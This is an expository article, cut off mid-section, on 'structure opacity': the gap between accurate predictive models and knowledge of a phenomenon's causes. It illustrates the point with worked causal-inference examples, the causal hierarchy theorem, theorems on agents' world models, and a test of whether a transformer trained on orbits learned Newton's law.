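# Structure opacity: accurate predictive models of phenomena whose causes are not understood

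## What structure opacity is

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues showed in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors do no better than chance at this. The network's accuracy does not show what differs between men's and women's eyes or what causes the difference.

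Structure opacity occurs when a model accurately predicts a phenomenon, such as a disease, a protein's shape or the weather, but scientists do not know, or only partly know, the phenomenon's causal structure. That structure consists of which variables bring about which others, and how. Structure opacity differs from model opacity, in which people do not understand how the model reaches its output. For example, a neural network may have millions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow what they jointly compute. Structure opacity can occur even with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

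| | Causes of the phenomenon known | Causes wholly or partly unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Model transparent** | Newton's law of gravity, applied to a planet's orbit | An 1885 formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, before quantum theory; a decision tree that predicts a disease from mutations |
| **Model opaque** | A network that reproduces the results of a physics simulation in less computing time | A deep network that predicts a disease from mutations; the retinal network |

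Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, draw nearly the same distinction. They use "interpretability" for being able to follow a model's inner workings and "explainability" for being able to map those workings onto existing scientific knowledge. Newtonian gravity has both. They also discuss networks that physicists train to imitate a slow simulation. They argue that a black box is adequate for this purpose because most of the scientific understanding comes from the simulation, and physicists can test where the imitation breaks down. Explainability differs a little from the columns of the table, because it concerns the fit between a model and existing knowledge, while the columns separate cases by whether the causal knowledge exists at all.

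The top right cell is the one that people tend to forget. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible lines in the light of hydrogen:

λ = 364.5 nm × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, …

For n = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. A schoolchild can check the arithmetic, so the model itself is transparent. Yet Balmer could not explain why hydrogen emits light at the wavelengths the formula gives, and neither could other physicists until Niels Bohr's early quantum theory. Boge and Grünke use the episode in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* to show that this kind of ignorance is older than machine learning.

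Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, add a case from medicine. A molecular biologist wants to understand how mutations in a genome lead to a disease. She can use a decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, or a deep network, which passes the data through many layers of simple computing units. Facchini and Termine argue that she will find the two equally opaque, since neither helps explain how the mutations cause the disease. A branch of the tree might predict disease when mutation A is present and mutation B is absent, and she can check each of those steps without learning what mutation A does inside a cell. Their argument departs from what they describe as the received view, that opacity is a by-product of a model's complexity, which would make the tree transparent and the network opaque.

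"Equally" is perhaps a little strong, because the tree gives her a short list of mutations to investigate and the untouched network does not. But the list does not explain the mechanism, and the case still seems to show that making a model simple enough to read does not, by itself, reduce ignorance about the world.

The table's columns also overlap. AlphaFold, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is hard to place. Gambhir and colleagues note that its design relies on a biological fact: parts of a protein that lie close together in space have correlated histories of mutation. This is knowledge about how a protein's folded shape affects its evolution, not about the forces that fold it. Scientists can therefore know enough about a phenomenon to build an excellent predictor while much of what produces it remains unknown.

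### Seeing, doing and imagining

The theory of causal inference, which owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, helps describe what is missing. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, which Facchini and Termine illustrate with salt and water. "What if I see salt in the water?" is a question about association, or what else to expect given an observation. "What if I add salt to the water?" is a question about intervention, or the result of an action. "What if I had added salt?" is a counterfactual question, about a case that did not happen. These form a ladder, in which information that is enough to answer questions on one rung is also enough for the rungs below, but not for those above. Observational data alone are enough only for questions about association, the lowest rung.

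A structural causal model carries the information for all three rungs. In the standard definition, as De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) give it in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, it has four parts: the variables V₁, V₂, … that the modeller wants to relate, a set of outside influences U, one function for each V, and a probability distribution over U. Each equation has the form

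Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ, the "parents" of Vᵢ, are its direct causes among the other variables, and Uᵢ is noise, everything else that affects it. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a diagram.

De Felice and colleagues warn about a model that attributes lung cancer to both smoking and coughing, since a reader might conclude that less coughing means less cancer. Their warning makes a convenient worked example. Suppose, as a simplification, that smoking causes coughing and also causes lung cancer, and that coughing and cancer have no effect on each other. There are three equations:

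smoking = f₁(U₁)
cough = f₂(smoking, U₂)
cancer = f₃(smoking, U₃)

In an invented group of 1,000 people, half smoke. Of the smokers, 80% cough and 10% get cancer; of the nonsmokers, 20% cough and 1% get cancer. Of the 500 people who cough, 400 smoke and 41 (8.2%) get cancer. Of the 500 who do not cough, 14 (2.8%) get cancer. Coughing therefore predicts cancer rather well, although it does not cause it. Smoking is the confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other.

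An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. Pearl writes it do(X = x), to keep it apart from merely observing that X has the value x. Within the model, the modeller replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose a perfect cough medicine silences everybody, so that do(cough = 0). The cancer equation does not contain coughing, so 55 of the 1,000 people get cancer just as before. Hence

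P(cancer | cough = 0) = 2.8%, but P(cancer | do(cough = 0)) = 5.5%.

Those two numbers differ because observing a variable is not the same as intervening on it. Answering a counterfactual question requires more than predicting the effect of an intervention. To work out whether a particular smoker with cancer would have avoided it as a non-smoker, we have to estimate her own noise term from her actual history, change the value of smoking, and run the cancer equation again.

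A causal account states what produces a phenomenon and correctly predicts the results of interventions on it. In this small world, "smoking causes cancer and coughing does not" is part of one. The best predictions of a network trained to predict cancer from coughing alone are 8.2% for people who cough and 2.8% for those who don't. The explanation "the network gives a higher risk when the patient coughs" has high fidelity, meaning that it closely matches the behaviour of the model it explains, but it is useless for preventing cancer. It is a surrogate, an explanation that takes the place of a causal account by summarising or imitating what the model does, without stating what produces the phenomenon. One kind of surrogate is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one, such as a short decision tree fitted to a network's predictions.

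Anyone can spot the mistake about coughing because everyone already knows about smoking. Under structure opacity, nobody has that knowledge of the cause. The cause may not even be among the recorded variables, and a researcher with a faithful explanation of the model cannot tell whether a variable it uses is a cause, like smoking, or only a correlate, like coughing.

### Neighbouring terms

The term "structure opacity" has no settled use, but several writers have named similar ideas. Facchini and Termine distinguish three broad kinds of opacity, of which link opacity is the closest. Access opacity is difficulty in understanding the structure and working of the system itself, whether its training data, its learning procedure or the resulting model. It may result from a company's secrecy, a user's lack of training or the system's complexity. Semantic opacity arises when people can attach no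 useful meaning to the information a model stores or the inferences it performs. The weights of a deep network, for instance, are just the values that make the prediction error small. Link opacity occurs when a model used in science conveys too little about what matters for explaining, predicting and controlling the phenomenon. Facchini and Termine compare it to Emily Sullivan's "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about.

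Link opacity takes three forms, because what matters varies with the science. Causal opacity is the failure to reconstruct the chain of causes behind a prediction. Opacity of mechanisms is the failure to identify the parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. Opacity of laws depends on the kind of law. Some laws are only regularities between observable quantities, such as Charles's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its temperature. Facchini and Termine expect that a learning system could easily find this law from enough data. Gauss's law, by contrast, relates electric charge to the electric field, which physicists postulated to explain how charged particles act on each other at a distance, and no summary of observed quantities contains it.

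Link opacity and structure opacity usually occur together, but link opacity describes a model relative to what a scientist wants from it, whereas structure opacity depends on what is known about the phenomenon. For example, a network that imitates a well-understood simulation may convey nothing about causes, and so be link-opaque, even though physicists can identify the causes from the simulation's equations.

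In medicine, Ferretti and colleagues use the term "explanatory opacity". According to Goisauf and Cano Abadía (2022), in *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, the term means that a system may find patterns for which current medical knowledge has no clinical explanation. Ferretti and colleagues distinguish this from epistemic opacity, the lack of understanding of how the system works. Explanatory opacity is probably the closest term to structure opacity, although it is restricted to medicine.

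Boge and Grünke use the term "model-opacity", which, confusingly, means almost the opposite of model opacity as defined above. Their "model" is the missing physical model of the phenomenon, the underlying physics that makes a network's success possible. They arrive at the idea through an experiment by the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek, who trained networks on simulated particle collisions to separate signs of a hypothetical new particle from ordinary background events. The physicists then reweighted the data so that one variable, the reconstructed mass, carried no information. For one version of the particle, the network's performance fell to chance, so it had relied on mass. For another version, the network kept some ability until they also reweighted the data to remove the information in a variable related to the angles of the outgoing particles. The method reveals which physical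 quantities the network uses, but Boge and Grünke stress that it doesn't produce a physical model. Chang and colleagues also knew which variables to try because they had simulated the particle themselves. Physicists would not have that guidance with an unexpected signal from a new collider.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, and "learning opacity" for not understanding how training produced the network. Both terms concern the network, so someone who knew all the patterns it encodes might still know only correlations, and not what causes the phenomenon it predicts.

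Two similar terms, "structural opacity" and "causal opacity", are not synonyms for structure opacity. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, defines structural transparency as knowledge of how a program's code realises an algorithm, so "structural opacity" in her sense is ignorance about code. A programmer could remove it entirely without learning anything about disease or weather. "Causal opacity" has two meanings, even among overlapping groups of authors. For Facchini and Termine, it concerns the causes of the phenomenon. For Dominici and colleagues, in *Causal concept graph models* (Termine is again a co-author), it concerns which of the model's internal steps lead to which decisions. De Felice and colleagues distinguish this second kind of opacity from causal reliability, which a model has only if the structure of its decision-making is consistent with the causal mechanisms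 of the phenomenon. They say Dominici's models capture associations, not causal relations in the world.

### Only surrogates?

If science does not know what causes a phenomenon, one might conclude that interpretability can yield only surrogates. This claim has a strong and a weak version, which need different arguments. In the strong version, interpreting a model can never lead to a causal account, whatever else researchers do. In the weak version, interpretation cannot supply a causal account without further evidence, such as experiments on the phenomenon or independent theory.

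Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, give a good argument for the weak form. Researchers establish a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness (also called fidelity) by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the structure of the phenomenon. Suppose two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but one has an internal structure like the phenomenon's and the other has a quite different structure. Both are perfectly reliable, and both admit a perfectly faithful explanation, but only one of the explanations correctly describes the phenomenon's structure. A scientist who holds that explanation believes something true by luck, since her evidence would be the same if she held the other.

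One reply is to build causal assumptions into the model beforehand, so that a faithful explanation has to describe the right structure. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but answer that the structure then came from the assumptions. The same answer applies to much of the apparent opposition. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* argues that some machine-learning models can provide causal relations, and therefore causal explanations, when researchers use them for causal inference. But causal inference of Pearl's kind starts from background hypotheses, usually in the form of a diagram, which count as the further evidence or theory that the weak form allows.

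None of this establishes the strong form. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, provided that something outside the model supports it, and they leave open how much support is enough. Facchini and Termine come closer to the strong form when they write that learning systems lack the imagination to form hypotheses beyond the data, but their remark is about the systems, not the scientists who interpret them. Boge and Grünke speculate that no algorithm leads from a network's output to the underlying mechanism, so that even a being with unlimited powers of calculation might be unable to find it. But scientists can work out a mechanism without such an algorithm, as Bohr did for hydrogen. A single case would refute the strong form if a feature read off a network led to an experiment that confirmed a cause nobody had suspected. The weak form would survive,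 because the evidence would have come from the experiment.

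## Why accurate prediction does not reveal causes

Interpretation may fail to yield a causal account simply because the model never contained one. A network learns by adjusting its weights until its average error on the training examples is small. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, writes the quantity that training reduces as an expected loss:

R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], for (X, Y) ~ P

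Here X is the input, Y is the outcome, f is the function that turns inputs into predictions, L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and P is the distribution of the training data. Developers usually evaluate the trained f on a test set, a random sample from P that they did not use for training.

For a numerical outcome the usual penalty is the squared error, (Y − f(X))². Consider all the cases with one input value x, and suppose the model predicts the number c for them. Their average squared error is

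E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

The variance measures how much outcomes differ among cases with the same input, and the choice of c doesn't affect it. The other term is zero when c equals E[Y | X = x], the average outcome of those cases. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the network's predictions therefore approach the conditional expectation E[Y | X] during training. For yes-or-no outcomes and the usual logarithmic penalty, they approach the conditional probability. Both quantities depend on how often each combination of X and Y occurs (their joint distribution), not on what would happen if somebody changed X.

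### Three worlds with the same data

Let X be the level of a protein in a patient's blood and Y the severity of a disease, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Biologists do not know how the two are related. Here are three invented possibilities, in which the noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.

World A, where the protein drives the disease:
X = N₁ and Y = 0.6X + N₂, with Var(N₁) = 1 and Var(N₂) = 0.64

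World B, where the disease drives the protein:
Y = N₁ and X = 0.6Y + N₂, with the same variances

World C, where a hidden condition U, normal with variance 1, drives both:
X = √0.6 U + N₁ and Y = √0.6 U + N₂, with Var(N₁) = Var(N₂) = 0.4

In world A the variance of Y is 0.6² × 1 + 0.64 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. World B gives the same numbers with X and Y exchanged. In world C each variable has variance 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the covariance is √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. Since the means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, all three worlds have the same distribution of data. The best prediction of Y is 0.6x in each, with an average squared error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

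Now suppose doctors set every patient's protein level to 2. This intervention, do(X = 2), replaces the equation for X with X = 2 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In world A, Y becomes 0.6 × 2 + N₂, which has mean 1.2. In world B, the equation for Y does not contain X, so the mean of Y stays at 0. It also stays at 0 in world C, where Y depends only on the hidden condition and its own noise.

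| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Best prediction of Y when X = x | 0.6x | 0.6x | 0.6x |
| Average squared error of that prediction | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean of Y under do(X = 2) | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the prediction 0.6x under do(X = 2) | 0.64 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Mean of X under do(Y = 2) | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The error of 2.44 is the variance of Y, which is 1, plus the square of the mistaken 1.2. A drug that lowers the protein would help patients in world A but would not affect the disease in the other two. Yet a network trained in any of the three worlds would learn the same function. The sentence "predicted severity rises by 0.6 for each unit of protein" would be a faithful explanation of that function in every world, but it would be part of a causal account only in world A.

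Data from more patients would not help tell the three worlds apart, because the correlation is 0.6 in all of them. The standard error of the estimated correlation would fall from about 0.064 with 100 patients to about 0.0006 with a million, but the estimate would still fit all three worlds. An experiment that raised the protein would distinguish world A from the other two, and distinguishing world B from world C would take another experiment, on the disease itself.

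The example is unusually clear-cut because the noise is normal. If the noise is not normal, or the relation is curved, the joint distribution can contain evidence of the direction of causation. Some methods look for this evidence, but they have to assume something about how the noise enters the equations.

### When more variables help

Measuring more variables can rule out some causal diagrams. In the smoking example, smoking causes both coughing and cancer. Among smokers, those who cough have the same 10% risk of cancer as those who do not, so coughing and cancer are independent once we know whether somebody smokes. A researcher with records of all three variables could see this pattern, which would count against a direct arrow from coughing to cancer.

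But the diagram cough ← smoking → cancer implies the same pattern as cough → smoking → cancer, in which coughing makes people smoke, and cancer → smoking → cough, in which cancer does. Diagrams are Markov equivalent when they imply the same independences among their variables, both unconditionally and given the values of other variables. No test of independence can distinguish between Markov equivalent diagrams. We use what we already know about coughing to reject the idea that it makes people smoke.

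Causal structure is easier to recognise when two arrows point to the same variable. Suppose smoking and asbestos exposure each cause cancer and are unrelated in the general population. Among cancer patients they become related, because a patient who never smoked is more likely to have been exposed to asbestos than one who did. Neither the chain smoking → cancer → asbestos nor its reverse implies this pattern.

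*Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes a family of algorithms that start by linking every pair of variables, then delete the links between variables found to be independent. They then orient the arrows that meet at a common effect, along with any others whose direction follows. At best the researcher gets the Markov equivalence class, with some links still undirected. Even that requires correct independence tests and no unmeasured confounders, so it excludes world C by assumption. With only two variables, the tests cannot determine the direction of causation.

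Other algorithms score whole diagrams by how well they fit the data and always return one complete diagram, but that diagram can contain errors. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* reports that one such algorithm, by Kalainathan and colleagues, found a certain true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. In 95 runs, it included one arrow that did not exist. A complete diagram therefore does not show that the data determined every arrow in it.

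### The causal hierarchy theorem

Independence tests use only part of the information in a joint distribution. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that limits what any method can learn about causes from the rest. The theorem concerns Pearl's three kinds of question, which the paper treats as layers: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

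If M* is the true structural causal model, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one when every model that agrees with M* on all the lower-layer facts also agrees with it on all the higher-layer facts. If intervention collapsed to association, for instance, a scientist could correctly read the effects of interventions off any model that fit the observed distribution, even if that model was wrong. By the theorem, the set of structural causal models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero. Loosely, if somebody picked a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that it had a collapse would be 0.

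Bareinboim and colleagues show that every model has a rival with the same observational distribution but different effects of interventions. The exceptions allowed by "almost always" all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. For example, if X copies a fair coin and Y copies X, the observational and interventional distributions determine every counterfactual. The real world may also be an exception, since nobody picked it at random, but observation alone would still not determine the effects of interventions.

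They build the rival with the trick illustrated by world C. If the variables in the true model influence one another, the rival can reproduce the observed distribution with a single hidden variable that drives all of them, and no observed variable affects any other. If the variables in the true model do not influence one another, the rival adds an influence that leaves no trace in the observations. In their example, two fair coins determine whether each patient receives a treatment X and whether she makes a recovery Y. Doctors treat the patient when the coins match. The patient recovers if coin 1 shows heads, and also if she receives treatment while coin 1 shows tails and coin 2 shows heads. That last case never arises, because doctors do not treat patients whose coins differ.

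In the records, therefore, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, which means treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. A world in which treatment has no effect on anyone would produce the same records. But treatment does have an effect in the world of the two coins, despite the lack of correlation. If doctors treated everybody, three quarters would recover there, compared with half in the world where treatment has no effect.

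The observed association can even be the opposite of the causal effect. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug when they see that symptom. The drug always saves resistant patients and always kills the others. Out of 1,000 patients, doctors treat 290, of whom 215 are resistant and survive. A network trained on these records would correctly predict survival for 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated ones. Treated patients survive more often because doctors mostly choose resistant patients for treatment. If everyone received the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody received it.

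Bareinboim and colleagues point out that neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power overcomes the limit. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the joint distribution, but that distribution is exactly the same under the rival models. Ibeling and Icard (2021) similarly show, in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of structural causal models, meaning a set that is negligibly small in the topological sense.

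Causal inference is still possible. Bareinboim and colleagues devote much of their work to inferring effects from observational data combined with a partial causal diagram. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also say that the field requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. In the protein example, if doctors measured the protein at birth and the disease appeared at sixty, they could rule out world B but not world C. Where the causes are well understood, scientists have good evidence for many assumptions of this kind. Under structure opacity they have good evidence for few, and the theorem gives them no reason to expect a more accurate network to substitute for the missing assumptions.

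### Many predictors, one dataset

In the protein example, one predictor is consistent with three different causal structures. Many different predictors can also fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in a 2001 essay, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In his example, a regression predicts an outcome from the best five of thirty variables. Many of the roughly 140,000 possible choices may give an error within 1% of the lowest.

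Models can predict almost equally well while relying on different variables. In world A, let X₁ be the original protein and X₂ a second protein that has no effect on the disease but has a correlation of 0.99 with X₁. Predicting severity as 0.6X₁ gives an average squared error of 0.640, compared with 0.647 for 0.6X₂ and 0.642 for 0.3X₁ + 0.3X₂. A test set of a few hundred patients would not reliably separate these predictors. Yet faithful explanations of them would disagree about which protein matters, and one would attribute the prediction to X₂ alone.

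With enough data, researchers could determine which of the two networks predicts better, since 0.640 really is lower than 0.647. More data can therefore reduce the Rashomon effect, but not the ambiguity between worlds A, B and C. Even so, the more accurate network need not be the one that uses causes. In world B, for instance, the best forecast of the disease uses the protein, which is one of the disease's effects. Accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between causal hypotheses, though it is a sensible one for choosing a forecasting model.

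### When good performance does require a causal model

However, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which performs well under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to obtain a payoff, such as a program that chooses a diagnosis. Its performance is measured by regret, the difference between the average payoff of the best possible policy and that of its own.

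Richens and Everitt represent a distribution shift as an intervention on the process that generates the data. They allow any intervention that changes a variable without consulting the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

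- The agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect its payoff. Diagnosis fits this description; steering a robot does not.
- The best policy is not the same in every environment. Otherwise an agent could succeed while knowing nothing about its surroundings.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of the allowed interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. The agent may know which shift has occurred, but it gets no chance to retrain.

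If an agent's regret is zero, then for almost all such tasks its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the payoff and never its average. If the regret is small, the choices determine only an approximation, which may omit weak causal links. The error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out low-regret policies.

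The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient has a disease, Y = 1, or not, Y = 0, and earns 1 for a correct bet and nothing otherwise. A researcher wants to know the probability p of disease under do(X = 1), where X is some exposure. She tells the agent that with probability q somebody has imposed the exposure, and that with probability 1 − q somebody has directly set Y to 0. When q is 1 the agent bets on disease, and when q is 0 it bets against. In between there is a value at which the two bets are worth the same:

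qp = q(1 − p) + (1 − q), so p = 1/(2q)

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. The researcher repeats the procedure for do(X = 0). If she gets a probability of 0.2, the exposure must influence the disease, because otherwise the two probabilities would be equal. Richens and Everitt extend this reasoning along chains of variables to reconstruct the whole diagram. They also recovered causal structure from agents' choices in simulated environments and studied how the errors varied with regret.

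High accuracy on an ordinary test set falls far short of meeting these assumptions. The test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, so a good score shows low regret only when the distribution does not shift. In world B, the prediction 0.6x has the lowest possible error on every such test set. After do(X = 2), its error is 2.44, while always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. To handle this shift in all three worlds, an agent would have to predict 1.2 in world A and 0 in the others. It would therefore need to know which kind of world it was in, which it could not have learned from training on the joint distribution.

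Richens and Everitt make the same point about supervised learning, in which a network learns from inputs with known outcomes. Adapting to shifts, they write, contains a hidden causal discovery problem that cannot be solved from the joint distribution without additional assumptions. They cite work by Patrik Hoyer and colleagues on such assumptions about additive noise. Inputs from the new environment can also help, even without their outcomes. If researchers know that a shift acted on the disease, and protein levels then change, the disease must affect the protein.

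Richens and Everitt suggest that their theorem could help scientists understand causes, because one could always extract a causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust agent. They contrast this with AlphaFold, which they cite as an example of accurate prediction that did not improve understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Their argument seems right mathematically. But a scientist who wants to use the theorem must first establish that the agent has low regret under interventions, which requires knowing how the interventions turn out. She must also know which variables to shift. This knowledge is scarce when the causes are unknown, though an agent of proven robustness could still save her many experiments.

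### Agents with long-term goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace robustness to new environments with competence at new goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of them. In each state s the agent chooses an action a, which leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of these probabilities. They consider goals with up to n steps that the agent must achieve in order, and assume that for each goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its choices determine an estimate of every P = P(s′ | s, a) with an error of at most

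√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075. It shrinks as the agent masters longer goals.

The proof again looks for a switch between two options. The agent chooses between two goals that both involve trying action a in state s 100 times. One is to land in s′ at most k times, and the other is to land there more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of them. If the true probability of landing in s′ is 0.7, a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they were more accurate when the agents could handle longer goals.

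The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. An agent therefore cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising its choices.

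These theorems do not apply to a network that predicts a disease from a blood sample, because it makes one forecast per patient and pursues no goal over many steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities if the agent optimises only the immediate result of its next action, since the same policy can be optimal whatever those probabilities are.

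Even a long-term planner may lack the causal knowledge that a biologist wants. Suppose the state includes both a protein level and the severity of a disease at the same moment. An agent could plan perfectly from the probabilities of moving between states without knowing whether the protein affects the disease at that moment or the disease affects the protein, because almost any such probabilities are compatible with either direction. The agent's world model does contain some causal information, since it covers the effects of the agent's own actions. But Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

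### Varied data and reports of experiments

The three-world example may understate how much can be learned about causes from modern training sets. A large collection of medical records mixes data from different hospitals, countries and decades, and a language model's training text includes reports of experiments. Both may contain information that a single table of observations lacks.

Suppose a second hospital serves people whose diet raises the variance of their protein levels from 1 to 4 and changes nothing else. In world A, the best prediction of severity there is still 0.6x, because the diet does not change the equation for the disease. In worlds B and C, the covariance stays at 0.6 while the protein's variance is now 4, so the best prediction becomes (0.6/4)x = 0.15x. Comparing the two hospitals would therefore identify world A if it were the true one, without the researchers running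 an experiment.

This conclusion depends on knowing that the hospitals differ only in what acts on the protein. If world A is true but nobody knows about the diet, the data from the second hospital show only that the protein has variance 4, the disease has variance 2.08 and their covariance is 2.4. World B also fits these figures if the variance of the disease rose from 1 to 2.08, its effect on the protein rose from 0.6 to 1.15 and the variance of the protein's noise rose from 0.64 to 1.23. World B therefore requires three changes between the hospitals, compared with one for world A. Preferring world A is reasonable, but it assumes that hospitals differ in few of their causal mechanisms. Diverse data are therefore evidence for a cause only to the extent that there is evidence for this assumption.

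Ordinary training also tends to waste the differences between hospitals. If developers pool the records without labelling them by hospital, the network again learns from a single joint distribution, and the causal hierarchy theorem still applies. Labels would help, but the theorem of Richens and Everitt covers shifts in every relevant variable, and a handful of hospitals provides a far narrower range. Richens and Everitt do expect that robustness to fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal structure.

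Experimental data make a bigger difference. If researchers assign protein levels at random, neither a hidden condition nor an earlier state of the disease can influence them, so E[Y | X = x] equals E[Y | do(X = x)]. The training procedure that gave 0.6x in all three worlds now gives 0.6x in world A and 0 in worlds B and C. The network and the squared error are unchanged, so the obstacle was the source of the data.

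Language models can learn the results of experiments from written reports. A model trained on the report of a drug trial has information about an intervention, so the hierarchy theorem does not rule out that it can correctly answer questions about the drug's effects. Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagree about whether high scores on tests of causal reasoning show that language models reason causally. For a phenomenon whose causes are unknown, though, the more basic problem is that the literature usually lacks the decisive experiment. A model might still combine a trial in which a drug lowered a protein with another in which the same drug eased a disease, and infer that the protein is a cause of the disease. That inference fails if the drug also acts on the disease by another route, so someone would have to check whether it does.

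Many of the networks that raise the problem of structure opacity were trained on data that contain no reports of experiments. For example, the network that predicts sex from the retina was trained on photographs paired with each patient's sex, which no experimenter had assigned.

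## Testing whether trained models have learned known causes

The retinal network's training did not particularly favor using causes, but the network may have learned to use them anyway. Nobody can check, because nobody knows what makes men's and women's eyes differ. When science already knows the causes of a phenomenon, researchers can test a model that predicts it accurately. They construct a case in which a model that relies on the causes would give a different answer from one that relies on correlates. Setting every patient's protein level to 2 created such a case.

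Sometimes a theory supplies the right answer to compare with a model's, as Newton's laws do for planets. Where theory is weaker, as it is for genes, an experimenter can alter a gene and measure the result. These tests also give indirect evidence about models that nobody can check in this way. If accurate models usually turned out to rely on the known causes, a biologist would have some reason to expect that an accurate model of a disease she does not understand relies on the disease's actual causes.

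### Orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be without knowing why it moved that way. Newton explained the ellipses with a force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, had also learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, so they knew what caused the planets' motion. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, the transformer's average squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays put.

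Their test relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data leave the choice open. Under Newton's laws a planet's future depends only on its state, which consists of the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun. Vafa and colleagues invented a quantity that depended only on the state and fine-tuned the transformer on 100 examples of it, meaning that they continued its training on those examples. They recorded what the fine-tuned copy, m, predicted at other points on other orbits. After repeating this with 100 invented quantities, they calculated a score for each pair of points xᵢ and xⱼ:

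I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E[(m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ))²]

The average is over the 100 fine-tuned copies. The score is close to zero when the copies make similar predictions at the two points, and far below zero when they do not. Vafa and colleagues computed the same score for an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, its scores would follow the oracle's, but they did not. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

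Next they fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force, using about 10,000 solar systems, and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three did not contain the distance r. The search returned Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to the predictions of an oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar states.

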